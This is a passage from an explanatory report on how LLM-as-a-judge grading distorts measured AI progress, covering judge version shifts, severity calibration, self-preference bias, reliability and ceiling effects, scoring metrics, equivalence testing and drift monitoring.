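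In Zheng's interpretation, reviewers stopped rewarding elaborate prose once language models made it easy to produce. The timing fits this explanation poorly. The human figure is close to zero from the 2023 conference onwards, but reviewers wrote their reviews for that conference in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out on 30 November. The yearly figures are also noisy, and the human figure had already dropped close to zero in 2020 before recovering.

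The study can't show whether reviewers became harsher overall, because it puts each year's scores on a common scale before comparing them. If every reviewer had taken a point off every paper in 2025, the results would be the same. It also can't show whether individual reviewers changed their standards. Submissions grew from 935 to 11,667 a year, so many of the later reviewers must have been new.

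Another possibility is that reviewers' standards never changed. Suppose reviewers always cared only about the research, not the vocabulary. In 2018, elaborate prose took effort and may have come mostly from careful authors, so it would have been more common in better papers. By 2025, anyone could get it from a language model, so that link would have weakened. The human figure would then fall towards zero, while the figure for a machine that rewards long words directly would not. The random word lists can't rule this out, since random words were never a sign of a careful author. Zheng's design relies on changes in the papers pushing both raters' figures in the same direction, which may not happen here.

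An automated scorer that doesn't change could in principle also track how strict human graders are overall. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) evaluated ETS's e-rater as a way to keep the GRE essay scale stable. If human marks fall from one year to the next while e-rater's stay level, the humans may have become stricter. But that inference requires e-rater to score both years' essays equally well. This is doubtful when the later essays come from AI, because e-rater disagreed with human graders on essays by GPT-4o and Gemini.

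## Language models as graders, and what happens when they are replaced

A language model that never changes can apply one standard to work from any year, as in the study of conference reviews. But the judge models used in most benchmarks rarely stay the same for long. Companies update or withdraw them, and people who run benchmarks often switch to a newer judge, hoping it grades better. Each new judge may be stricter or more lenient than the last.

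Sunkavalli measured the effect on scores by studying 12 judge models the way testing organisations study human raters. The audit used 2,377 school essays: 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 English essays from a 2012 competition for automated scorers. Every judge marked the same essays at least three times, though one became unavailable before the English round.

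### Similar correlations, very different marks

On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3, the most lenient judge, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest, averaged 189 below them. The judges' correlations with the human marks were similar despite this 219-point spread in severity. Each essay's total is the sum of five criteria marked in steps of 40 points, so these two judges differed by an average of more than one step per criterion.

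The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who marked each essay. This makes them an unreliable standard for calling a judge too harsh, but the spread between judges doesn't depend on them.

The English essays have a better human baseline, because two trained raters marked each one. The two raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the model judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with only two people exaggerates the contrast. But by standard deviation, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people. Every judge was also harsher than the human raters on all four sets of essays.

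How severely a judge grades also depends on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics without changing their meaning, the judges' ranking from lenient to harsh changed considerably for the English rubric but stayed nearly the same for the Portuguese one.

Some judges also compress the scale, marking weak essays too high and strong ones too low. On the Portuguese essays, they averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern arises because some of the highest human marks were high by chance. Each English essay had two human marks, which made it easier to separate compression from chance. The compression was real in two of the four sets, absent in one and reversed in the other. Where it is real, a judge understates progress, because it marks down a new model's better answers more than an old model's weaker ones.

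### Five version changes, five shifts

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the Portuguese essays:

| Change of judge | Change in average mark, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. If a school marked one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, scores would drop by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation, even if the students wrote equally well. Switching from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite would create a false gain of almost the same size. In an AI benchmark, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would make a model that writes 100 points better than its predecessor look 33 points worse.

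All the judges ran on one hosting service, so changes in its software may have contributed to the shifts. The service also cut off Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study. After that, a benchmark that relied on Sonnet 4 as its judge could not have used it to grade a new model's answers.

Two of Sunkavalli's predictions about severity failed. One was that a new version could change severity while its agreement with human marks stayed the same, but agreement changed in four of the five pairs. Someone who tracked only agreement would probably have noticed that the judge had changed, but not whether scores had gone up or down.

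The second was that correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with people. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, far below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test could have detected only large reversals. Severity clearly matters for average scores, but there is no good evidence that it matters for choosing the judge that agrees best with people.

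### Newer judges are not always harsher

Three of those five changes made the judge harsher, which fits a common belief that newer models grade more strictly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this belief on research proposals based on machine-learning conference papers. They used three pairs of downloadable models with frozen weights, so the hosting service couldn't have changed the models. They later added GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which they could access only through OpenAI's service.

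The table gives the shifts in standard deviations, first on 48 anchors (a fixed test set that includes some deliberately sound and flawed proposals) and then on a larger pool of other proposals:

| Change of judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 harsher | 0.11 harsher |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
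| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 harsher | 0.73 harsher |

Gemma's shift on the pool could be due to chance. Four pairs are too few to tell which direction is more common, but they show that newer judges are not always harsher.

A newer model may also have more information about the subject, so Zhang and Yang gave both versions the same background facts. This barely narrowed the difference between their scores, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect as relevant ones. The versions seem to assign different scores even when they have the same information.

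Gemma's average shift was small, but it combines two large shifts in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations harsher than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, which puts the two groups 1.23 standard deviations further apart. A benchmark that switched to Gemma 4 could therefore show faster progress from weak models to strong ones, even if Gemma 4 regraded all the old answers.

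### When a judge gives almost everything the same score

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each one and listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It failed when it turned its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread of scores, and the problem did not appear when the same model graded code reviews. A benchmark's developers could easily miss this problem if they had tested the judge on a different task.

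Bunching like this flattens a trend. Suppose a judge gives 93% of a model's answers a 7 and the rest a 6, for an average of 6.93. If the next model's answers are much better and all get a 7, the average rises by only 0.07. Mistral 3.2 also gave higher marks on average than 3.1, so a benchmark that switched from 3.1 to 3.2 could show a sudden jump followed by a plateau, regardless of how much the models being graded had improved.

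Milder bunching may be common. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 marked answers about meetings on a 10-point scale. Compared with human marks, its scores fell into only three groups, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. A judge like that can't reliably distinguish a 6 from a 9, and improving models are likely to score in that range.

Pairwise comparison avoids some of these problems. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that single scores would probably fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge changed. But a new judge can also rank the answers differently. When Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3 as the judge, 39% of the proposals in the top 30% were different, far more than when the same version marked the proposals twice.

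### Does a newer judge grade better?

A change of judge would be easier to accept if the new one were reliably more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested judges' accuracy on four sets of answers with known human judgements. The judges were four successive releases of MiniMax, a Chinese model, and four sizes of Qwen3.

MiniMax models' accuracy in choosing the better of two answers never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant. On a set of deliberately tricky pairs, accuracy rose from 46% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 62% with the next size up. Further increases in size helped less. On another set, the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.9% and the smallest scored 77.9%, even though the largest has almost 20 times as many parameters.

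The better judges were less biased but still had faults. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and the newest MiniMax model changed 14.7%.

These results cover two model families, and the MiniMax releases were close together. Judges improve over longer periods, as the proof-grading results for GPT-4o and o3 show. But when an old judge and a new one give different estimates of how much AI has improved, a later release date isn't enough reason to trust the new judge's estimate.

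### Repeating the grading makes scores stable, not accurate

Evaluators often have a judge mark each answer several times and average the marks. In Sunkavalli's audit, this was hardly necessary for consistency. Nine of the 12 judges reached a reliability of 0.80 across repeats with a single marking, and the other three needed two. At least 38% of the variation between repeats came from a randomness setting that users can turn down.

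Sunkavalli assessed accuracy on the English essays by comparing the judges' errors with the typical difference between the two trained raters. Even after three markings, the best judge's errors were smaller than that difference on only one of the four sets. Repeating the grading reduces random error but doesn't change how harshly a judge marks.

Majority votes have the same weakness. When Yang and colleagues polled the smallest Qwen3 model five times instead of once, its accuracy on the tricky pairs rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it kept making the same mistakes. Juries of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent. MathArena's jury of models from three companies is more likely to catch errors than one model polled three times, but only where the three models make different mistakes.

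### Calibrating a judge with anchor essays

The simplest way to correct for a judge's severity is to have people and the judge mark the same small set of essays, then adjust all the judge's marks by the average difference.

Sunkavalli tested this on essays outside the anchor set. The judges' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Stretching the scale as well as shifting it reduced the error to 154. Most of the improvement came from the first 10 anchors, and much of the error remained because the judges and people also disagreed about individual essays.

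Those disagreements make calibrated scores a poor basis for decisions about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, the older Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After calibration with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its pass/fail decisions were still wrong.

Calibration works much better for averages, because many disagreements cancel out. With 100 anchors for each version, the false 133-point drop from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 shrank to 0.1 points on average. A single calibration could still be off by about 13 points in either direction, so smaller trends could be calibration error.

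The anchors also have to resemble the work being graded. Asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones changed some judges' severity by more than half a standard deviation, even on the same essays. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma 3 gave all the anchors between 6 and 8 points, too narrow a range for comparing the two versions' scales. Converting the scores based on those anchors made the difference between the versions' averages far larger than it was in the original scores. Using only answers by 2023 models as anchors would carry a similar risk, because they wouldn't show how the judge marks better work.

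### Detecting a change with 20 essays

A check that needs no human marks can detect a change of judge. The old and new versions mark the same 20 essays, and a statistical test shows whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. In Sunkavalli's simulations, the check detected each of the four largest version shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms about 5% of the time.

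Detecting the fifth shift, of 19 points, took about 100 essays. The difference between two versions' marks varied from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair. Even with the smallest standard deviation, 47, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10 points, so a 19-point shift is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 essays, that standard error falls below 5. An evaluator who keeps the old marks can run this check even after the old judge is no longer available.

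Zhang and Yang propose a longer check of about 200 gradings, because a difference in averages doesn't show what kind of change has happened. It asks three questions in order:

1. Does the new judge give more than half the anchors the same score, or fail to separate sound work from flawed work? If so, don't use it, since no conversion can restore differences that it never recorded.
2. Has the order of the answers changed more than it does when one version marks them twice? If so, re-mark the old answers with the new judge or keep the old judge.
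3. Has only the general level moved? If so, calibrate.

They set the cut-offs after seeing much of their data, so the check needs more testing. It gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs, one from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek.

### When the judge is weaker than the model it grades

The newest models are often better than the judge that grades them, and a weak judge can make improvement look like decline. Suppose a judge grades models by comparing their answers with its own on 100 yes-or-no questions, of which it gets 80 right. An older model gets 85 right, including the same 80. Its 15 wrong answers also match the judge's, so it scores 95. A newer model gets 95 right, again including those 80. It shares only 5 wrong answers with the judge, so it scores 85.

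*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a language model judge always reverses the ranking when there are two possible answers and the better models are right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly. When Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on a large multiple-choice test, supplied the answer key for ten leading models, their ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

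A judge that gives the right verdict 95% of the time can still rank two models in the wrong order, because it can score one 5 points too high and the other 5 points too low. Without more information about the judge's errors, we can be sure of the order only when the models' true scores differ by more than 10 points, and leading models often differ by much less.

### How much can human labels fix?

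A small number of expert verdicts can correct a judge's average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard method, called prediction-powered inference:

corrected score = judge's average on all answers − (judge's average − experts' average) on the answers both marked

Suppose a judge passes 72% of 10,000 answers. On 200 other answers from the same model, it passes 74% and experts pass 66%. The judge is 8 points too lenient, so the corrected score is 64%. Having the judge mark another million answers would barely improve this estimate, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 that the experts marked.

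Dorner and colleagues worked out how many expert labels this kind of correction can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', then

largest possible saving factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

A factor of 2 means that 500 expert labels combined with the judge are as useful as 1,000 expert labels alone. The main result is that the factor can't exceed 2 when the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers.

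For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 10 of the 100. The judge makes as many mistakes as the model, so it is a poor tool for counting the model's mistakes. If it passes 5 wrong answers and fails 5 correct ones, ρ is 0.44 and the saving factor is only about 1.25.

The result applies to pass-or-fail scores when the judge is right at least half the time, experts label a random sample of answers, and the corrections are right on average. The same limit holds for the standard method when judges give probabilities instead of verdicts. In the experiments with pass-or-fail verdicts, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

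The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge with a reference solution and a marking scheme may be able to grade a proof it couldn't have written. Choosing which answers the experts mark, instead of sampling them at random, can also help, though Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely got past a factor of 2 at the frontier.

Later studies report better results for corrected judges but don't overturn this result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a corrected judge can give a more precise estimate than the experts' labels alone. The advantage is largest when the evaluated model's true score is near 50%, and it grows as the judge gets more accurate. Saving up to half the labels is still useful, but the advantage is smaller for a strong new model that scores near 90%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad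 Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of wrongly passing and wrongly failing answers into the estimate, and allows these rates to differ between kinds of answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge's bias can differ from one evaluated model to another, so applying the same correction to two models can exaggerate the difference between them. In some of the paper's tests, the uncorrected comparison was accurate only because the judge's bias happened to be about the same for both models. To measure a trend, experts therefore need to label some answers from every new model, since labels from the previous generation aren't a safe substitute.

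Pairwise comparison doesn't remove the need for labels either. If a judge prefers longer answers, the comparisons alone can't show whether those answers are better or the judge is biased towards length, according to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026). Researchers can use a few trusted labels to test each judge for this bias. Among the 15 judges in that study, it was strong in cheap models and absent in leading ones.

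### Do judges favour their own answers?

When it marked olympiad proofs, o4-mini seemed to favour its own. This bias is hard to measure, because a good model should rank its own answers highly. To get around this, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each model ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them.

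On average, each judge ranked its own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight favoured themselves, by between 0.32 places (a small Qwen model) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol). The published figures give Sol's answers an average rank of about 1.7 when Sol judged them and 4.7 when the others did. If a benchmark replaced Sol with a judge from another company, Sol could fall from near the top to the middle even though the model itself had not changed.

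The usual precautions did little to reduce the bias. It was still 1.26 places after the rubric was removed. The names were already hidden, and revealing them reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. The judges seem to prefer something in the answers themselves, such as their style or reasoning. Doctors hadn't finished their own blind review, so it isn't yet clear whether the models overrated their own answers or the other judges underrated them.

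Other tasks show much less self-favouring. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and AI-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could be chance. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges slightly favoured their own model family and a third slightly disfavoured its own. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-favouring in the one model it could test, though it could have missed a small effect.

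The type of task may explain why an earlier question-answering study found a much larger effect, as Žatuchin suggests. A medical answer contains a model's beliefs about medicine, so the same model will tend to agree with it when acting as the judge, whereas a product description mostly rewords facts the model was given.

All five models in Žatuchin's data strongly favored AI writing in general. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. This preference is a particular risk for benchmarks such as GDPval, which compare AI work with a professional's. Replacing their human experts with an automated grader could raise AI win rates even if the work stayed the same.

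## How to tell a real plateau from a measurement error

Random grading noise generally can't explain a flat trend in scores on open-ended work, though people often cite it as the cause. Noise makes each average less certain, but it raises scores as often as it lowers them.

Suppose four successive models have true average scores of 60, 65, 70 and 75, and each measured average has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The true gain is 5 points per model. If someone repeated the evaluation many times, the measured gain per model would average 5, and about 95% of the measured gains would be between 1.5 and 8.5. A single evaluation could badly understate or overstate progress, and the two errors are equally likely.

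Random error in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. Release dates have almost no error, so this barely affects plots of scores over time. But when essay scores are plotted against scores from another benchmark with a reliability of 0.8, the line will be 20% too shallow on average.

### When reliability shrinks a gain

Random error also shrinks a gain that researchers express in standard deviations, because it widens the spread of scores while leaving the difference between the averages alone:

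observed standardised gain = true standardised gain × √reliability

*Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) derives how measurement error shrinks the standardized difference between groups when group membership doesn't depend on the scores, as with answers from two different models. Suppose the newer model's essays are 0.5 points better, and the true quality of each model's essays has a standard deviation of 0.6. The true gain is then 0.83 standard deviations. If the marks have a reliability of 0.5, their standard deviation is 0.85, so the observed gain is still 0.5 points but only 0.59 standard deviations.

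The formula assumes that the marks are equally reliable for both models. If the reliabilities are R₁ and R₂, and the true spread is the same for both models, the reliability under the square root becomes 2R₁R₂/(R₁ + R₂). Falling reliability can therefore make steady progress look like a slowdown. If reliability drops from 0.8 to 0.5 over several generations, an early gain of half a point appears as 0.75 standard deviations and a later gain of the same size as 0.59.

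Poor reliability does affect comparisons between groups, though often only slightly. Karvelis and Diaconescu also quote several psychology papers that make the opposite mistake and say it doesn't matter for such comparisons. *A standard for test reliability in group research* notes that raising reliability beyond 0.80 changes results little. Correcting for the GRE Writing section's reliability of 0.76 would raise GPT-4's essay gain over GPT-3.5 from about 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations, which hardly narrows the gap with Quantitative.

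### What does flatten a trend

A scoring ceiling makes steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose essays are graded on a six-point scale and their quality has a standard deviation of 0.6. Three successive models each raise the average quality by half a point, from 5.0 to 5.5, 6.0 and 6.5, but no essay can score above 6. The measured gains are therefore 0.44, 0.33 and 0.17. The ceiling can be detected from the share of essays with the top mark, which rises from 5% to 20%, 50% and 80%.

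Coarse marks distort trends less than people might expect. Suppose every answer from one model deserved 3.6 and every answer from the next deserved 4.4. A grader who gave only whole marks would give them all a 4, and the gain would vanish. But if each model's answers varied around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.6, some would round up and others down, and the average marks would be almost exactly right. Coarse marks flatten a trend when the answers are very alike, or when the grader bunches answers of different quality together, as Mistral Small 3.2 did with research proposals.

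Graders who become stricter can hide a gain completely. A single change of grader is as likely to exaggerate a gain as to hide it, because the new grader may be either harsher or more lenient. A false plateau lasts only if standards keep rising as the work improves, for example because graders get used to better answers.

Errors in yes-or-no decisions shrink a gain in a predictable way. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that a grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the pass rate that results from both kinds of error, from which it follows that

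observed gain = true gain × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a true rise from 50% to 80% looks like a rise from 60% to 78%. The shrinkage of GDPval's win rates is the special case where the two error rates are equal. If the error rates stay constant, the trend becomes shallower but doesn't go flat unless the grader is guessing.

If graders make more errors because newer answers are harder to judge, the gain can disappear altogether, as in the earlier GDPval example.

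When the error rates are known, the paper's formula recovers the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the newer model in the first example, (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 gives back 80%. Subtracting the judge's 10-point overestimate of the older model from the newer model's 78% would instead give 68%. The formula works for both models if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, even though the newer model is right more often. Dividing by 0.6 restores the size of the gain but also magnifies its uncertainty, so the correction does not recover the lost precision.

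### How large a gain can an evaluation detect?

Suppose the quality of one model's essays varies with a standard deviation of 0.6 on a six-point scale, and graders' severity varies with a standard deviation of 0.3. If each model writes n essays and has its own set of k graders, who share the essays equally, the standard error of the difference between the models is

√(2 × 0.6²/n + 2 × 0.3²/k)

The first term comes from the essays and the second from the graders. When the same grader marks both models' essays, the grader's severity cancels out, so the second term disappears. The table shows how often each design would detect a true gain of half a point. A gain counts as detected if the measured gain is at least about twice its standard error.

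| Design | Standard error | Chance of detecting the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 essays per model, a different grader for each model | 0.45 | 20% |
| 300 essays per model, a different grader for each model | 0.43 | 22% |
| 30 essays per model, ten different graders for each model | 0.20 | 68% |
| 30 essays per model, one grader marking all 60 blind | 0.15 | 90% |

When a different grader marks each model's essays, increasing the number of essays from 30 to 300 makes almost no difference. The newer model would score lower than the older one in 13% of the 30-essay evaluations, even though its essays are really half a point better. Spreading the same 30 essays over ten graders helps far more than adding another 270, and it requires no extra marking. Having one grader mark both models' essays works best in this example.

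### How the choice of scale bends a trend

Some language models seem to acquire an ability suddenly, after several smaller versions showed almost none. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. By the same argument, steady progress can look like a plateau.

Suppose a model adds two numbers whose sum has five digits, and it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match score, which gives credit only when all five digits are right, has an expected value of p⁵. A partial-credit score, equal to the fraction of digits that are right, has an expected value of p.

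| Chance of getting a digit right | Partial credit | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

Partial credit rises by 10 points at every step, while exact match rises by 5 points at first and by 41 at the end. A small test makes the early part of the exact-match curve look even flatter, because a model with p = 0.3 gets only about one sum in 400 right and will probably score zero on a test of 100.

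Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, exact-match scores rose sharply with model size. When the researchers scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, the smaller models also scored above chance on exact match, so they had some ability to do the arithmetic.

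"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. At most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring methods showed sudden jumps. In a set of jumps that another researcher had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two methods, exact match and multiple choice. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities a model gives to the options are from the right answer.

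Other researchers found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, to test copies of models saved during training, and plotted the results against training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Accuracy, the Brier score, and the probability given to the correct choice all started to improve only once the loss fell below a certain threshold.

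The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. Quanta Magazine reported similar objections from other scientists. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learns it. The scoring method can therefore create a false jump or plateau, but it doesn't explain every jump or plateau.

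Exact match is a reasonable way to grade when only a fully correct answer is useful. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so a jump in usable answers may be real even when the underlying skill grew steadily. Human graders can also use an all-or-nothing scale, as METR's maintainers did when they decided whether to merge a patch. To find out whether a model is getting closer to success, researchers need a score that gives partial credit.

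### Why points in two formats are not the same unit

In the table above, the same improvement, from 80% to 90% of digits right, raises one score by 10 points and the other by 26. So if a model gains 26 points on a machine-scored mathematics test and 10 on an essay rubric, that doesn't show it improved more at mathematics than at essays.

Converting the scores to another unit helps only if the new unit represents the same amount of improvement in both formats. In terms of odds, a rise from 50% to 60% equals a rise from 90% to 93%, since each multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. This is a reasonable way to allow for a ceiling, but multiplying the odds by 1.5 may take a different amount of improvement on mathematics problems than on essays. Standard deviations of human scores have the same weakness, because they depend on how much the people who took each test differed.

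We can check whether essay scores rose using their own scale, but comparing their improvement with that of mathematics requires a common unit, and the answer may depend on the unit we choose. In METR's software results, for example, merge rates rose more slowly than test scores in points but about as fast in proportion to their averages.

### Why a few models can't separate a slope from a step

The dispute over whether merge rates went flat in 2025 rested on five models. With so few models, a steady rise and a single step look similar even if the data are perfect. Suppose scores rise by exactly 5 points from each model to the next, giving 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. A single step, with the first two models at 22.5 and the other three at 35, still accounts for 75% of the variation in those scores, with a typical error of 3.5 points.

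Real scores have errors of about that size. Each of METR's merge rates, for example, has a standard error of about 4.4 points. The step would often fit such data at least as well as the true slope. More models help only if they add information about the trend, and five variants of one model released in the same month would add very little.

### Tests for a suspected plateau

The first step is to have the current grader re-mark old answers, as testing organisations do in trend scoring. Tracking average marks works better than tracking agreement, which doesn't show the direction of a change. In Sunkavalli's simulations, a check on agreement with human marks detected the change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% with 50.

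Evaluators should save the old system's answers rather than rely on rerunning it, because a deployed system can change between official releases. Zhang and Esposito estimated how fast the interviewing agent Zara's quality changed for reasons its change log didn't explain. At that rate, after about five weeks the uncertainty about its current quality is as large as the biggest change they measured around any release. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden jumps.

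The next step is to have graders score old and new answers mixed together, without knowing which is which or seeing earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested how such information affected judge models that marked answers from 0 to 5. In one condition the judge received only the task, the answer and the rubric. In a second, the prompt also identified the answer as a revision, and in a third it added a previous score. That score was a random number below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the answer. The paper concludes that prior scores compromise the independence of the judge's evaluation.

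Hiding the labels may not be enough if newer models have a recognisable style. A simple check is to ask graders to guess which answers are newer. If they do much better than chance, their expectations could still affect the marks.

The graders should overlap as well. Having one person grade everything removes differences in severity, but that person may prefer one model's style. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two graders, having at least one grader work on every batch, and estimating severity within batches before reporting any trend. They would treat each version of a judge model as a separate grader.

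Both generations should also do the same tasks. In the essay example, suppose half the variance in quality comes from some prompts being easier than others. If both models answer the same 30 prompts and one grader marks everything, the standard error falls from 0.15 to 0.11.

Pairing also prevents a change in the tasks from looking like a change in the model. Zhang and Esposito couldn't pair interviews because the applicants were different each time. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% between March and May. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants to jobs posted in April but only 44% in August. Either shift could have affected how smoothly the calls went, though a real improvement is still the more likely explanation for most of the rise.

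The next step is to check each criterion separately for a ceiling. An average can be well below the maximum even when most of the criteria behind it can't go any higher. In more than 90% of Zara's interviews, the median score across the checklist areas was full marks, so the overall index could rise only through a few areas. When many answers already have the top mark, evaluators can use harder tasks or compare the two generations' answers directly.

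### Testing for equivalence

If the gain is still close to zero after these checks, the last step is to check whether the data can rule out a gain large enough to matter. A statistically non-significant result doesn't rule one out. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes such a result as only an absence of evidence for a difference. The difference may be zero, or the study may have been too small to detect it.

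An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual method, two one-sided tests:

1. Choose the smallest difference that would matter, preferably before seeing the data.
2. Test whether the data rule out a gain at least that large.
3. Test whether they rule out a loss at least that large.

If both tests succeed, the two models are equivalent for practical purposes. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval fits entirely between the two limits. A claim of "no meaningful progress" only requires ruling out a meaningful gain.

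Suppose the smallest essay gain that matters is 0.3 points and the measured gain is 0.05:

| Design | 90% interval for the gain | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A different grader for each model | −0.69 to 0.79 | undecided |
| One grader for both models | −0.20 to 0.30 | just misses equivalence |
| One grader and the same prompts | −0.13 to 0.23 | equivalent |

All three evaluations found the same small gain, and none of the gains is significant. Only the third supports the claim of a plateau.

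Sunkavalli used this test on the failed prediction that a judge's agreement with human marks would stay the same across versions. The limits were ±0.02 in weighted kappa, and none of the five pairs passed. From Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, the interval for the change ran from −0.013 to 0.030, which includes both no change and a change larger than 0.02, so there was no basis for calling that pair either stable or changed.

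The law-school exams are also inconclusive. Under the same assumption about A-minuses, and treating the exams as independent, the 90% interval for GPT-5.5's lead over o3 runs from about −0.3 to 0.5 grade points. These exams therefore can't rule out a gain of half a grade point, which would be a meaningful improvement.

### Did the system change, or the judge?

A company that continuously monitors its AI product has to decide what changed each time the scores move. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) automates that decision with two monitors. One tracks a strong judge model's scores on the product's new answers. The other regularly has the same judge score an answer from a fixed anchor set that people have already marked.

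A worse product lowers only the scores on new answers, while a harsher judge lowers the anchor scores too. So if the gap between the judge's marks and the human marks on the anchors changes, the judge has probably changed.

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate will eventually raise a false alarm if someone repeats it often enough as data come in. In Li's simulations, repeating a standard test after every new anchor mark raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

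Li's method avoids this by measuring evidence as the balance of a bettor who starts with one unit and bets repeatedly against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the balance ever reaches ten units is at most 10%, however often anyone checks it. The anchor monitor tests five criteria for change in either of two directions, so it raises an alarm only at 100 units, which keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 10%.

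The verdict depends on which alarms go off:

- If neither does, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm goes off first, alone, or within a set number of answers after the product alarm, the judge has changed.
- If the product alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within that window, the product has changed.

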